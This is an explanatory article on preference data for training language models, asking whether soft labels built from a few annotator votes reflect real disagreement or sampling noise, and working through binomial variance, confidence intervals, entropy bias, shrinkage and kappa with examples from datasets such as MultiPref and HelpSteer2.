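# Do soft labels in preference data record human disagreement or sampling noise?

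## How preference labels are collected and what a soft label records

Preference data record people's choices between texts written by an AI system. Companies and research groups use them to train language models to give answers that people like better. Usually an annotator, someone paid or invited to judge model responses, reads a prompt and two candidate responses and picks one. The prompt and its two responses are called a preference pair. Some datasets show the same pair to several annotators, and the pair's soft label is the fraction of them who chose each response. Several recent training methods treat that fraction as a measurement of how much people disagree, although it often comes from only three to eight votes.

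In MultiPref, a public dataset, four annotators judge each pair of responses. In one pair, the user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response is a 356-word numbered list of factors to consider. The other is 53 words long and opens by saying that it depends on personal preference. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives this pair as an example of annotators disagreeing about length. If three annotators preferred the long response and one preferred the short, the soft label would be 0.75, but it would not record why the fourth annotator disagreed.

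The three-to-one split may be an accident of which four people were asked. Perhaps 19 in 20 people would pick the long response and the four happened to include someone who wouldn't, or perhaps the public divides evenly and three of the four happened to choose the same response. Sampling noise is this difference between the soft label and the figure for the whole population, which arises because only a few people answered. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, show how much a label can change when more people answer. Five annotators had read a description of a woman on a bench wearing headphones and voted 3 to 2 that "a woman is listening to music" follows from it. Of 100 new annotators, 7 agreed and 93 said the statement neither follows from the description nor conflicts with it. Chance may not be the whole explanation,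 because the new annotators came from a separately screened pool.

The fourth annotator might also have answered differently on another day, which is within-person variation. Someone with no firm view on the necklace responses could pick the short one today and the long one tomorrow. The vote could have been a mistake, such as a misclick or a response read too fast. The annotators may have read the instruction differently, with three rewarding thoroughness and the fourth choosing the reply that a user would rather receive. Or the fourth annotator may like short answers and would choose the short one every time. This is stable disagreement, a difference between people that persists when each person answers again. The soft label is 0.75 in all of these cases, but a model trained to serve people with differing tastes needs the split to reflect stable disagreement.

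### From votes to a trained model

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set out the standard procedure in a project on summarising posts from the website Reddit. People first chose the better of two summaries of a post. The researchers then trained a reward model, a language model with an added output that returns a single number for a post and a summary, to give the preferred summary the higher number. In the last step another language model wrote summaries, received the reward model's number for each, and adjusted itself by reinforcement learning to earn more. What it maximised was

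reward = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for summary y of post x, π is the model in training and π₀ is the model it started from. The second term is a penalty, with weight β, for drifting away from the starting point. No annotator judges the summaries during this last step. Whatever the reward model has made of the votes, including votes cast by accident, is what the language model learns to satisfy.

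The link between scores and votes is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for the analysis of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A gap of about 1.1 gives 0.75, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it. Training lowers the average of −log sigmoid(r_winner − r_loser) over all the comparisons in the dataset.

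The formula gives each response a single score that is the same for all annotators. On this account, an annotator who votes for the lower-scoring response has misread a quantity that the others read correctly, and any of them was equally likely to make that mistake. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) describes this assumption as treating annotators like "interchangeable sensors of a single value system".

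The assumption can fail even when nobody misreads a response. If a third of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of three scores can reproduce those figures, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A.

### Hard labels, soft labels and the population split

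A hard label is a single recorded winner for a pair, usually one annotator's vote or the majority's. For the necklace pair the majority label is "long response wins", and the dissenting vote disappears. Under the Bradley-Terry loss that label, taken alone, rewards an ever larger gap between the two scores, since the loss keeps falling as the predicted probability climbs towards 1. The soft label behaves differently. With a gap of d between the scores, the loss becomes

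−0.75 · log sigmoid(d) − 0.25 · log sigmoid(−d)

which is lowest where sigmoid(d) = 0.75, at a gap of about 1.1. Entering the four votes as four separate training examples comes to the same thing, because their losses add up to four times this expression. The information goes missing when someone takes the majority, and also, of course, when nobody collects the other votes in the first place.

A soft label can at best approximate the population split, p*, which is the fraction of the target population that would choose response A if everyone were asked once. Halpern and colleagues treat each pair of responses as being judged by n annotators drawn at random from the population, and the soft label is the share of them who chose A. With four votes, the label can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, whatever p* is. Halpern and colleagues also define every annotator as having a fixed preference between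 any two responses, which excludes people who waver. Because the definition of p* used here only requires asking everyone once, it includes people who would answer differently the next time, so even a perfectly known p* would not measure stable disagreement.

Whoever builds a dataset also has to choose a target population, and the soft labels do not reveal that choice. Stiennon and colleagues hired labelers through a freelancing site and two labelling companies, kept those who agreed often enough with the researchers, and dismissed the weakest performers. A split among the remaining labelers is therefore a split within a group selected for agreement with the researchers. In MultiPref, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), two of the four votes come from annotators with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. A MultiPref soft label therefore reflects an artificial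 population, half expert and half not, and a 2 to 2 tie could mean that both experts preferred one response and both crowdworkers preferred the other.

### The main datasets

Few public datasets include several human votes on the same pair of chatbot responses, so researchers also use data from related tasks, in which people judge how harmful a prompt is, how safe a conversation is, or how two sentences are logically related. These datasets have far more votes per item, but their annotators were not choosing between two responses.

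| Dataset | Task | Items | Votes per item | What people rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Compare two chatbot responses | 10,461 pairs | 4 | The pair, with ties allowed |
| HelpSteer2 | Score two chatbot responses in turn | 10,681 pairs | 3 to 5 (average 3.4) | Each response, from 0 to 4 |
| Reddit TL;DR | Choose the better of two summaries | 64,832 pairs | Usually 1 | The pair |
| PRISM | Score replies to one's own prompts | 68,371 responses | 1 | Each response, from 1 to 100 |
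| Community Alignment | Choose the best of four responses | 233,319 comparisons | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | The set of four |
| ChaosNLI | Judge what follows from a short text | 4,645 items | 100 | A statement, or two rival explanations |
| DICES-990 | Judge a chatbot's safety | 990 conversations | 60 to 70 | The chatbot's last reply |
| DICES-350 | Judge a chatbot's safety | 350 conversations | 104 after exclusions | The chatbot's last reply |
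| PluriHarms | Judge the harmfulness of a request | 150 prompts | 100 | The prompt, from 0 to 100 |

Halpern and colleagues, who are among the most explicit in using soft labels as targets, report averages of 4.0 votes per pair for MultiPref, 3.5 for HelpSteer2 and 7.56 for Reddit TL;DR. The MultiPref figure appears to count all annotations collected, including ties, even though they left tie votes out and kept 9,413 pairs, about nine tenths of the dataset. According to *ResponseRank*, roughly 26 percent of MultiPref annotations are ties. Removing a tenth of the pairs cannot remove all of those, so many of the remaining pairs probably have fewer than four non-tie votes. The Reddit TL;DR figure covers only the 3,217 pairs with at least two labels, a twentieth of the whole.

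HelpSteer2 raises a different difficulty. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, asked annotators to score each response separately, so a "vote" for one response is something that later users compute from the difference between two scores. The makers also worked hard to get rid of disagreement. They called in two extra annotators when the first three diverged widely, kept the three sets of scores that agreed best, and then dropped about 10 percent of the samples because the scores still lay too far apart. A soft label computed from that release would understate disagreement by construction. Zhang and colleagues later published the individual annotations, including the samples that the first release had left out, which brings the total to about 12,000 pairs. (Halpern and colleagues list 21,000 pairs, which looks like a count of single responses.)

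Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, but each person scored replies to prompts that he or she had written. Unlike the other datasets, PRISM therefore has no item that two people judged, so it cannot show how people split on the same item. Community Alignment, presented by Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, is the closest to what we need to answer the question, because ten or more people from a pool of 3,603 annotators in five countries chose among the same four responses. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had the same 100 people rate every prompt, so one person's whole set of judgments can be compared with another's.

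Accounts of DICES give conflicting numbers of raters, probably because the dataset's own paper gives approximate figures in its introduction and more exact ones in its detailed sections. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) first reports approximately 70 and 120 annotations per conversation. The detailed sections explain that the researchers recruited 173 raters for the larger set, each of whom saw only some of the conversations, and collected 60 to 70 ratings per conversation. For the smaller set, 123 raters judged all 350 conversations, and the researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, leaving 104.

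Halpern and colleagues also test their method on a fourth dataset, PersonalLLM, where the ten "annotators" for each pair are reward models, not people. In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) had ten existing reward models each score eight responses to every prompt. Halpern and colleagues count each model's higher score in a pair as a vote. Zollo and colleagues state that they do not claim to depict human behaviour with high fidelity. If the ten models count as the whole population, the soft label equals the population split exactly. A reward model also gives the same text the same score each time, so the votes have no equivalent of a person changing their mind. Good results on PersonalLLM can therefore show that a method reproduces given fractions, but not whether fractions from human annotators record disagreement or noise.

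### From error to information

Researchers in language processing long regarded disagreement between annotators as a defect. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, trace this attitude to early tasks such as labelling parts of speech, where experts assumed a single correct answer. The researchers who first trained language models from preferences took the same view. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that its researchers agreed with each other only about 60 percent of the time when picking the best of four texts, and treats this as a complication for quality control. Stiennon and colleagues found that two labelers agreed on 72 percent of comparisons. Taking the most common answer of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent, but the team usually collected one label per pair to cover more pairs. They judged labelers by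 agreement with the researchers, a measure that does not distinguish different taste from carelessness.

Other researchers developed the opposite view over the same period. In 2020, Nie and colleagues described disagreement as an intrinsic property of populations, and in 2022 Barbara Plank introduced the term "human label variation" for legitimate differences between annotators, as distinct from errors. Zhang and colleagues apply the argument to preference data, attributing most disagreements to individual taste and unclear prompts. Xu and colleagues go further and argue that dataset makers should preserve such variation for its own sake. Aroyo and colleagues, who also hold this view, concede that distinguishing sincere differences of belief from rater error and poor task design needs more work.

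Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that where annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their labels is the correct target for training, "not a noisy estimate of it". This is easier to accept for a population than for a sample, and elsewhere they call the observed distribution an estimate, though a far better one than a single vote. One of their three datasets has 100 labels per item, but another has only 6.7 on average. The population's distribution may well be the right target, but a sample that small may still differ widely from it.

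## What a few votes reveal about one pair of responses

How far a small sample is likely to differ from the population is a matter of arithmetic, provided two conditions hold. The annotators must be a random draw from a population that the researcher can name, and no annotator's vote may depend on another's. Suppose that k of n annotators choose response A. The soft label is then p̂ = k/n, and the sampling noise is p̂ − p*. Over many repeated draws the noise averages zero, so the soft label is right on average. Its variance, which is the average squared noise, is

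Var(p̂) = p*(1 − p*) / n

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, prove that the share of n independent votes for A has variance p*(1 − p*)/n, where p* is the probability that a randomly chosen person votes for A. A single vote has variance p*(1 − p*), and averaging n independent votes divides that variance by n. The proof allows each person to have their own probability of choosing A, such as 0.6 for someone who wavers, so the formula also holds when people are undecided.

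### Four votes on a pair that divides 70 to 30

If 70 percent of the population prefers A, a soft label based on four votes has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 / 4 = 0.0525. Its standard deviation is about 0.23, so the label typically misses the population split by about 23 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues show that when researchers score predictions against soft labels, even a perfect model has an error equal to this variance averaged over pairs.

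The binomial formula gives the probability of k votes for A as C(4, k) · p*^k · (1 − p*)^(4−k), where C(4, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the four annotators.

| Votes for A | Soft label | If p* = 0.5 | If p* = 0.7 | If p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 6.3% | 24.0% | 65.6% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 25.0% | 41.2% | 29.2% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 37.5% | 26.5% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 25.0% | 7.6% | 0.4% |
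| 0 | 0 | 6.3% | 0.8% | 0.01% |

About 25 percent of 70/30 pairs therefore look unanimous, 26 percent look tied, and 8 percent have a majority for the less popular response. An evenly divided pair looks unanimous one time in eight, and a 90/10 pair shows some dissent about a third of the time. A three-to-one vote, as in the necklace example, is common in all three columns.

### How paid annotator pools break the assumptions

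Almost nobody draws annotators at random from a population of users. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) attributes the shortage of representative datasets to the cost of annotation and the reliance on crowdworkers. Community Alignment is a partial exception. Its first annotators were demographically skewed, so Zhang and colleagues recruited a second wave from the missing groups and built a balanced subset for each country.

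Entry tests make a pool of annotators even less like a random sample. *HPSv3* (2025) describes a test in which people comparing images had to match professional artists' reference answers on at least 16 of 20 pairs. Someone who agreed with the artists on 90 percent of pairs would pass about 96 percent of the time. The chance of passing falls to about 24 percent for someone who agreed on 70 percent, whether the mismatches come from carelessness or from a consistent preference for other images.

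Filtering votes after they are collected has a stronger effect. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) kept the three judgments per pair, out of up to five, that agreed best, as HelpSteer2 had. If five annotators only named a winner, at least three would always agree, and this rule would make every pair look unanimous. The annotators instead used a six-point scale, which leaves some variation. *HelpSteer3-Preference* credits the filtering, along with strict recruitment and quality control, for the dataset's high inter-annotator agreement. For the earlier HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues and their vendor discarded about half of all annotations and removed annotators who consistently disagreed with the others.

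The formula also fails for MultiPref because every pair is rated by a fixed mix of two experts and two crowdworkers. If every expert preferred A and every crowdworker preferred B, each set of four votes would tie and there would be no sampling noise, but the formula would still give a typical error of 25 points. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The experts and crowdworkers named opposite winners on 9.2 percent of these pairs, which Jha attributes to the choice of annotators. Sampling noise alone could produce a figure that size. If all four people came from one population that split 82 to 18 on every pair, then, leaving ties aside, the two groups would name opposite winners on about 9 percent of the pairs where each group agreed internally.

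Votes stop being independent when something influences several annotators at once. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators managed by one company mostly gave clear verdicts, while those managed by another gave more near-ties. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained people to judge more strongly, though easier prompts could also explain the difference. An experiment with 410 annotators, reported in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), found that people who saw a language model's suggested labels shifted towards the model's distribution. Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of votes:

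n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation that the shared influence creates between two annotators' votes on a pair. At ρ = 0.2, four votes are worth 2.5 independent ones, and no number of votes is worth more than five. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies this approach to a panel of AI judges. Evidence on people is thinner. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found almost no such effect in votes from Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, but prompts there hardly ever repeat, so the data cannot reveal much about several people judging the same pair.

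### The range of splits that fit the votes

Even when votes are random and independent, one soft label is compatible with many population splits. A 95 percent confidence interval is calculated so that, over repeated samples, about 95 percent of such intervals contain the population share p*. The textbook formula is p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed share and n is the number of votes. For three votes out of four, the interval runs from 33 to 117 percent, and for four out of four, it has zero width. With four votes on a 70/30 pair, the interval contains p* only 68 percent of the time.

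Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, show that more votes do not reliably cure this. For an even split the textbook interval succeeds 95.1 percent of the time with 17 votes, but 90.4 percent with 18 and 91.9 percent with 40. For samples of 40 or fewer they recommend either an interval based on a Bayesian prior or the Wilson interval, which is

(k + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± [z√n/(n + z²)] · √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n)), with z = 1.96

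The Wilson interval keeps every candidate p* for which the observed label would lie within 1.96 standard deviations, using the standard deviation that the candidate itself implies. The "exact" interval uses binomial probabilities directly and succeeds at least 95 percent of the time for every p*. Brown and colleagues consider it wastefully wide. For an observed 75 percent, the two give:

| Votes for A | Wilson 95% interval | Exact 95% interval |
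|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 30% to 95% | 19% to 99% |
| 6 of 8 | 41% to 93% | 35% to 97% |
| 15 of 20 | 53% to 89% | 51% to 91% |
| 75 of 100 | 66% to 82% | 65% to 83% |

With four or eight votes, the data do not even establish that most people prefer A. If all four voters prefer A, the Wilson interval for the share of people who prefer it is 51 to 100 percent, and the exact interval is 40 to 100 percent.

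The number of votes needed for a chosen margin of error m comes from setting 1.96 · √(p*(1 − p*)/n) equal to m and solving for n:

n = 1.96² · p*(1 − p*) / m²

Since p* is unknown, the safe choice is to set it to 0.5, where the variance is largest. The number of votes needed is then 0.9604/m², or about 96 for a margin of 10 points and 384 for a margin of 5 points. A pair with a 70/30 split would need about 81 and 323. Four votes on an evenly divided pair leave a margin of 49 points. Li and colleagues found too few human votes in existing datasets, so they had an AI model cast ten votes per pair and treated the result as a high-fidelity estimate. However, even ten independent votes can leave a margin of 31 points.

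A better formula would still need many votes per pair. *The Price of List Replicability* (Chen, Bastan et al., 2026) restates the general result that any method for estimating the bias of each of several coins to within ε, whatever the biases are, needs a number of tosses per coin that grows as 1/ε². Each preference pair is such a coin, and each vote is a toss. A margin of error of 10 percentage points on all 10,461 MultiPref pairs would take about a million votes, and the dataset has about 42,000. Pooling information across pairs can reduce the number of votes needed, but only if the pairs have something in common.

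### Why entropy comes out too low

Entropy condenses a split into one measure of disagreement:

H(p) = −p · log p − (1 − p) · log(1 − p)

With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum of 0.693 at an even split. Researchers who have only a soft label usually substitute p̂ for p*. Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, explain why this underestimates the entropy on average. The entropy curve bends downwards, so noise towards unanimity lowers the estimate more than equal noise towards a tie raises it.

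A pair that splits the population 70/30 has an entropy of 0.611. The entropy estimated from four votes is 0 when they are unanimous, 0.562 when they split three to one either way, and 0.693 when they tie. Weighted by how often each outcome occurs, these estimates average 0.457, which is a quarter too low. The average would be 0.40 with three votes and 0.54 with eight, so a dataset with more votes per pair can appear to contain more disagreement even when the populations are identical.

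The size of the shortfall follows from the curve's second derivative, −1/(p(1 − p)). To a first approximation the bias is half the second derivative times the variance of p̂. The p*(1 − p*) terms cancel, leaving −1/(2n). The Miller-Madow correction adds this amount back, and its general form is

H_MM = H(p̂) + (K − 1)/(2n)

where K is the number of possible answers. With two answers and four votes it adds 0.125, which raises the average for the 70/30 pair to 0.582, much nearer the true 0.611. For a single pair the correction can mislead, because a tie receives 0.818, more than any two-way split can have. A variant in *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* (2023) counts only the answers that actually appear. Unanimous pairs then stay at zero, and the average reaches only 0.551. The error bound for Miller-Madow in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions*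 (2014) requires at least 15 observations per possible answer, or 30 votes on a preference pair.

### Shrinking extreme splits towards the average

The other pairs in a dataset offer some help with this one. If populations are rarely unanimous, four matching votes more often come from a moderately divided pair than from a truly one-sided one. Bayesian statistics expresses such background knowledge as a prior, a distribution of plausible values of p* before anyone looks at the votes on the pair in question. A convenient choice is the Beta(a, b) distribution, which acts like a earlier votes for A and b earlier votes for B. After k of n annotators choose A, as Brown and colleagues set out, the updated distribution is Beta(k + a, n − k + b). Its mean is

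(k + a) / (n + a + b)

Suppose a prior with a = b = 2 fits the rest of the dataset. Four votes out of four then give an estimate of 6/8, or 75 percent, instead of 100, and three out of four give 62.5 percent. This prior counts as much as four votes, so with four actual votes the estimate lies halfway between the soft label and the prior's average of 50 percent. With a hundred unanimous votes, the prior would matter little and the estimate would be 98 percent. If most pairs in the dataset were lopsided, a weaker prior such as a = b = 0.5 would fit better, and four unanimous votes would give 90 percent.

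With a well-chosen prior, shrinkage reduces the average squared error over many pairs. But it cannot distinguish the truly one-sided pairs from the other unanimous ones, so it pulls them all towards the middle.

### Sorting pairs into "contested" and "agreed"

Some research depends on sorting individual pairs, such as Zhang and colleagues' work on diverging preferences. They select pairs on which annotators chose different winners, excluding those where every annotator gave a tie or only a slight preference. By this rule, 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge, with three to five annotations per pair. The exclusion removes some pairs that nobody felt strongly about, but a pair on which people would split 90/10 still qualifies if one annotator happens to come from the 10 percent and feels strongly.

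Such sorting can mislabel many pairs. If a pair counts as contested when at least a fifth of the population takes the minority side, and the population splits in a dataset are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, then 60 percent of the pairs are contested. A researcher with four votes per pair labels a pair contested if there is any dissent and agreed otherwise. A third of the pairs labeled agreed are actually contested, and 22 percent of those labeled contested are actually agreed, so 26 percent of all pairs are mislabeled. The two kinds of error happen to cancel in this case, so the researcher still reports the correct total of 60 percent contested. If the splits cluster nearer the middle, as with the a = b = 2 prior, 58 percent of the unanimous pairs are contested.

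## Estimating disagreement across a whole dataset from few votes per pair

A researcher may be able to estimate how many pairs are contested without being able to tell which ones are. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) illustrate this with coins in *Learning Populations of Parameters*. Someone flips each of many coins twice, without knowing their biases. About a quarter of the coins land heads twice, a quarter land tails twice, and half land once each way. Two flips give almost no information about any one coin, but the combined results show that nearly all the coins must be close to fair. Heads and tails are equally common, so the average bias must be near one half. If some coins leaned towards heads and others towards tails, more of them would have landed the same way twice.

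Preference pairs with two votes each work in the same way. If the population divides evenly on each of 10,000 pairs, the two annotators will agree on about 5,000. If it splits 90/10 on every pair, with A favoured in half of them and B in the other half, they will agree on about 8,200. The agreement rate across the dataset also improves estimates for single pairs. In the first dataset, two votes for A are most likely due to chance, and the best estimate of p* stays near one half. This is the shrinkage described in the previous section, with the prior estimated from the dataset.

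### Recovering the distribution of splits

With two votes per pair, the share of pairs on which both annotators chose A estimates the average of p*² across the dataset. If a pair has four votes and three are for A, both annotators chose A in three of the six possible combinations of two, so the pair contributes 3/6 to the estimate. Larger combinations of votes give estimates for higher powers in the same way. Tian and colleagues prove that t votes per pair are enough to estimate the averages of p*, p*², and so on up to the t-th power, and that the vote counts contain no further information about the distribution. A computer then searches for a distribution of splits whose averages match the estimates.

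They tried the method on Norwegian records of about 8,000 dog litters, using only litters with at least ten puppies. The chance that a puppy is male averaged 0.497 across litters, and the square of that chance averaged 0.249. These figures are close to the 0.5 and 0.25 expected if every litter had a chance of exactly one half, so there was no sign that some litters lean towards males. They could also check the method against the truth on a dataset of 25,156 airline flights, because each flight had at least 50 records of whether it left late. Using ten or fewer records per flight, the method closely reproduced the distribution of lateness rates calculated from all the records.

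To measure how far an estimated distribution lies from the true one, statisticians use the earth mover's distance. Picture each distribution as earth piled along a line from 0 to 1. The distance is the least work that turns one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it travels. In symbols,

W(P, Q) = ∫₀¹ |F_P(x) − F_Q(x)| dx

where F_P(x) is the share of pairs whose split is at most x under distribution P, and F_Q(x) is the same share under Q. If every pair truly splits 50/50, an estimate that puts them all at 45/55 is 0.05 away. An estimate that makes half of them unanimous for A and half unanimous for B is 0.5 away.

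With t votes per pair, a plain histogram of soft labels has an error of order 1/√t, however many pairs there are. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, prove that a better estimate exists. Their method counts the pairs with no votes for A, one vote, two votes and so on, then picks the distribution that makes those counts most probable. With N pairs, its error is of order 1/t as long as t is no larger than about log N. Beyond that, the error falls more slowly, as 1/√(t log N). MultiPref has 10,461 pairs, and the natural logarithm of that number is 9.3, so four votes per pair probably fall in the faster range, although the theorem does not specify the constant. In that range, doubling the votes per pair halves the error bound, compared with a 29 percent reduction for the plain histogram.

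These are rates of improvement, and the guarantees at four votes per pair are weak. The upper bound on error that Tian and colleagues prove includes a term π/t, where t is the number of votes per pair. With four votes that term is 0.79, and the largest possible distance between two distributions is 1. They also prove that every method has an average error above 1/(4t) on some distribution, or about 0.06 with four votes, even with unlimited pairs.

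That floor exists because different distributions can produce the same votes. Suppose that in one dataset the population splits are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. In a second, 44 percent of pairs split 50/50 and the other 56 percent split about 89/11, with A the favourite in half of those and B in the other half. With four annotators, each possible number of votes for A, from zero to four, is expected on exactly a fifth of the pairs in both datasets. No analysis of the vote counts could therefore tell the datasets apart, even though 60 percent of pairs are contested in the first and 44 percent in the second, using the earlier threshold of a one-fifth minority.

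### Agreement above 50 percent

A much simpler quantity answers a narrower question, which is whether the votes differ at all from coin flips. Two randomly chosen annotators agree on a pair if both choose A or both choose B:

P(agree) = p*² + (1 − p*)² = 1 − 2p*(1 − p*)

Let μ be the average of p* over the dataset. Since the average of p*² is μ² + Var(p*), the expected agreement over all pairs is

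agreement = 1 − 2μ(1 − μ) + 2Var(p*)

If a random draw decides which response is called A, and annotators do not favour a position, μ is one half and the formula becomes

agreement = 0.5 + 2Var(p*)

If every vote were a fair coin flip, p* would be one half on every pair, its variance across pairs would be zero, and annotators would agree half the time. Agreement reliably above 50 percent rules this out. The test takes little data. Four votes on each of 10,000 pairs give 60,000 comparisons between two votes, and under coin flipping the agreement rate across them has a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. With only 100 pairs, the standard error is 2 points.

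Rejecting the coin-flip hypothesis shows that response A is more popular on some pairs than on others, but not that people disagree with one another. A 70/30 split could arise because 70 percent of people always choose A or because each person chooses A 70 percent of the time. Votes that look like coin flips could also come from people with firm tastes. If half the population always preferred the longer response and the other half the shorter, p* would be one half on every pair.

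The assumption about order affects the baseline for chance agreement. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how people read the responses they compare, tested whether annotators favoured the first or second response and found no sign of it. In MultiPref, however, Jha reports 1.78 labels for response B for every label for response A. If every annotator chose B 64 percent of the time without reading the responses, they would agree on 54 percent of pairs, so 54 percent is the safer baseline. Randomly swapping A and B after voting would not help, because it would not change which votes agree. The skew might instead come from better responses having appeared second more often, in which case the 54 percent baseline is too strict.

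Ties also change how much agreement to expect by chance. Jha finds that the two experts on a MultiPref pair disagree 50.1 percent of the time. If that figure treats a tie as a third answer, the experts agreed more often than chance would predict. With the 26 percent of ties that *ResponseRank* reports and the same skew towards B, two people answering at random would agree only about 36 percent of the time, compared with nearly 50 percent for the experts.

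### What kappa measures

Published papers more often report Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that chance scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1:

κ = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

Taking chance as 1 − 2μ(1 − μ), the formula above gives

κ = Var(p*) / [μ(1 − μ)]

which is 4Var(p*), or twice the agreement rate minus 1, when μ is one half. The 72 percent agreement between labelers that Stiennon and colleagues found in their summarisation project would therefore mean a kappa of 0.44 and a variance of 0.11, if the order of the summaries was random.

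Medical researchers use kappa as a measure of reliability. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* explains reliability as the share of variation in measurements that comes from true differences between patients, with the rest counted as error. When patients are much alike, the same amount of error makes up a larger share of the variation, so reliability is lower. By the same logic, a dataset that compares responses of nearly equal quality will have a low kappa even if its annotators are careful. "Error" is also an unfortunate label here, because it covers everything that makes two annotators choose differently on the same pair, including lasting differences in taste.

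The agreement rate also shows how much of the spread in a dataset's soft labels is sampling noise. For n independent votes per pair,

Var(soft label) = Var(p*) + (1 − agreement) / (2n)

The second term is the sampling variance p*(1 − p*)/n averaged over pairs. If two annotators agree 75 percent of the time and each pair has four votes, the two terms are 0.125 and 0.031. Sampling noise then accounts for a fifth of the variance in the soft labels.

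The kappas available for real chatbot data do not fit these formulas exactly, because they are quadratic-weighted and computed on graded preferences. Zhang and colleagues report 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Quadratic weighting penalises a disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale, so on MultiPref's five-point scale two slight preferences in opposite directions count a quarter as much as two strong ones. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* treats reliability as an intraclass correlation, the correlation between repeated measurements of the same thing. Read as intraclass correlations, both figures indicate that pairs differ, but that most of the variation in individual graded votes arises within pairs.

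Removing the samples that annotators disagree on most can raise kappa without changing anyone's opinion. For the helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues report an initial kappa of 0.465, which rose to 0.706 after improvements and to 0.791 after they removed the samples with the widest remaining differences. Clearer guidelines could have reduced real confusion, but the filtering would raise kappa even if the votes were random. The kappas above 0.8 that they report for HelpSteer3-Preference are hard to interpret for the same reason.

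### Two datasets with the same agreement

Agreement and kappa depend only on the variance of p*, so very different datasets can have the same values. For example, the population might be unanimous on half of the pairs in a "mixed" dataset and evenly divided on the other half. Two annotators would always agree on the unanimous pairs and agree half the time on the others, for an overall agreement rate of 75 percent. In an "85/15" dataset, every pair splits about 85 to 15, with either response equally likely to be the favourite. Two annotators would then agree with probability 0.85² + 0.15², which is also about 75 percent. By the earlier definition, half of the pairs in the mixed dataset are contested, but none in the 85/15 dataset are.

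With two votes per pair, nobody could tell the datasets apart. A third vote doesn't help either. The chance that three annotators are unanimous is 1 − 3p*(1 − p*), which depends on the same average of p*(1 − p*) that determines agreement, and in both datasets it comes to 62.5 percent. Only with the fourth vote do the expected counts separate:

| Dataset | 4 to 0 | 3 to 1 | 2 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
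| Mixed | 56.25% | 25% | 18.75% |
| 85/15 | 53.1% | 37.5% | 9.4% |
| Beta-binomial with the same agreement | 54.7% | 31.3% | 14.1% |

Even splits are twice as common in the mixed dataset. With 500 pairs, the standard error on either percentage of even splits is below 2 points, so the gap would be easy to see. HelpSteer2 mostly has three annotators per pair, so it is little use here. MultiPref has four, but if individual tie votes occur independently at the rate in *ResponseRank*, all four annotators choose one response over the other in only about 29 percent of its pairs. That would still be around 3,000 pairs, though annotators may give fewer ties when one response is plainly better.

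The 85/15 dataset also shows a limit of the variance calculation above. Sampling noise makes up only a fifth of the variance in its soft labels, but the other four fifths come from which response happened to be called A. The population splits 85/15 on every pair. About 47 percent of pairs will show dissent among four annotators, but which pairs do so is entirely due to sampling noise, so a method that used dissent to learn which prompts are controversial would be learning only noise.

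The last row of the table comes from the most common way of fitting a distribution to such counts. The beta-binomial model assumes that the population splits follow a Beta(a, b) distribution, the same family that served as a prior in the previous section, and gives the probability of k votes for A as

P(k) = C(n, k) · B(k + a, n − k + b) / B(a, b)

where B is the beta function. *Interval estimation and optimal design for the within-subject coefficient of variation*, which uses the model for repeated yes-or-no ratings of patients, gives the variance of the underlying probabilities as μ(1 − μ)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two ratings of the same patient. For preference pairs, ρ is the kappa of the formula above. With random order a equals b, and

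κ = 1 / (2a + 1)

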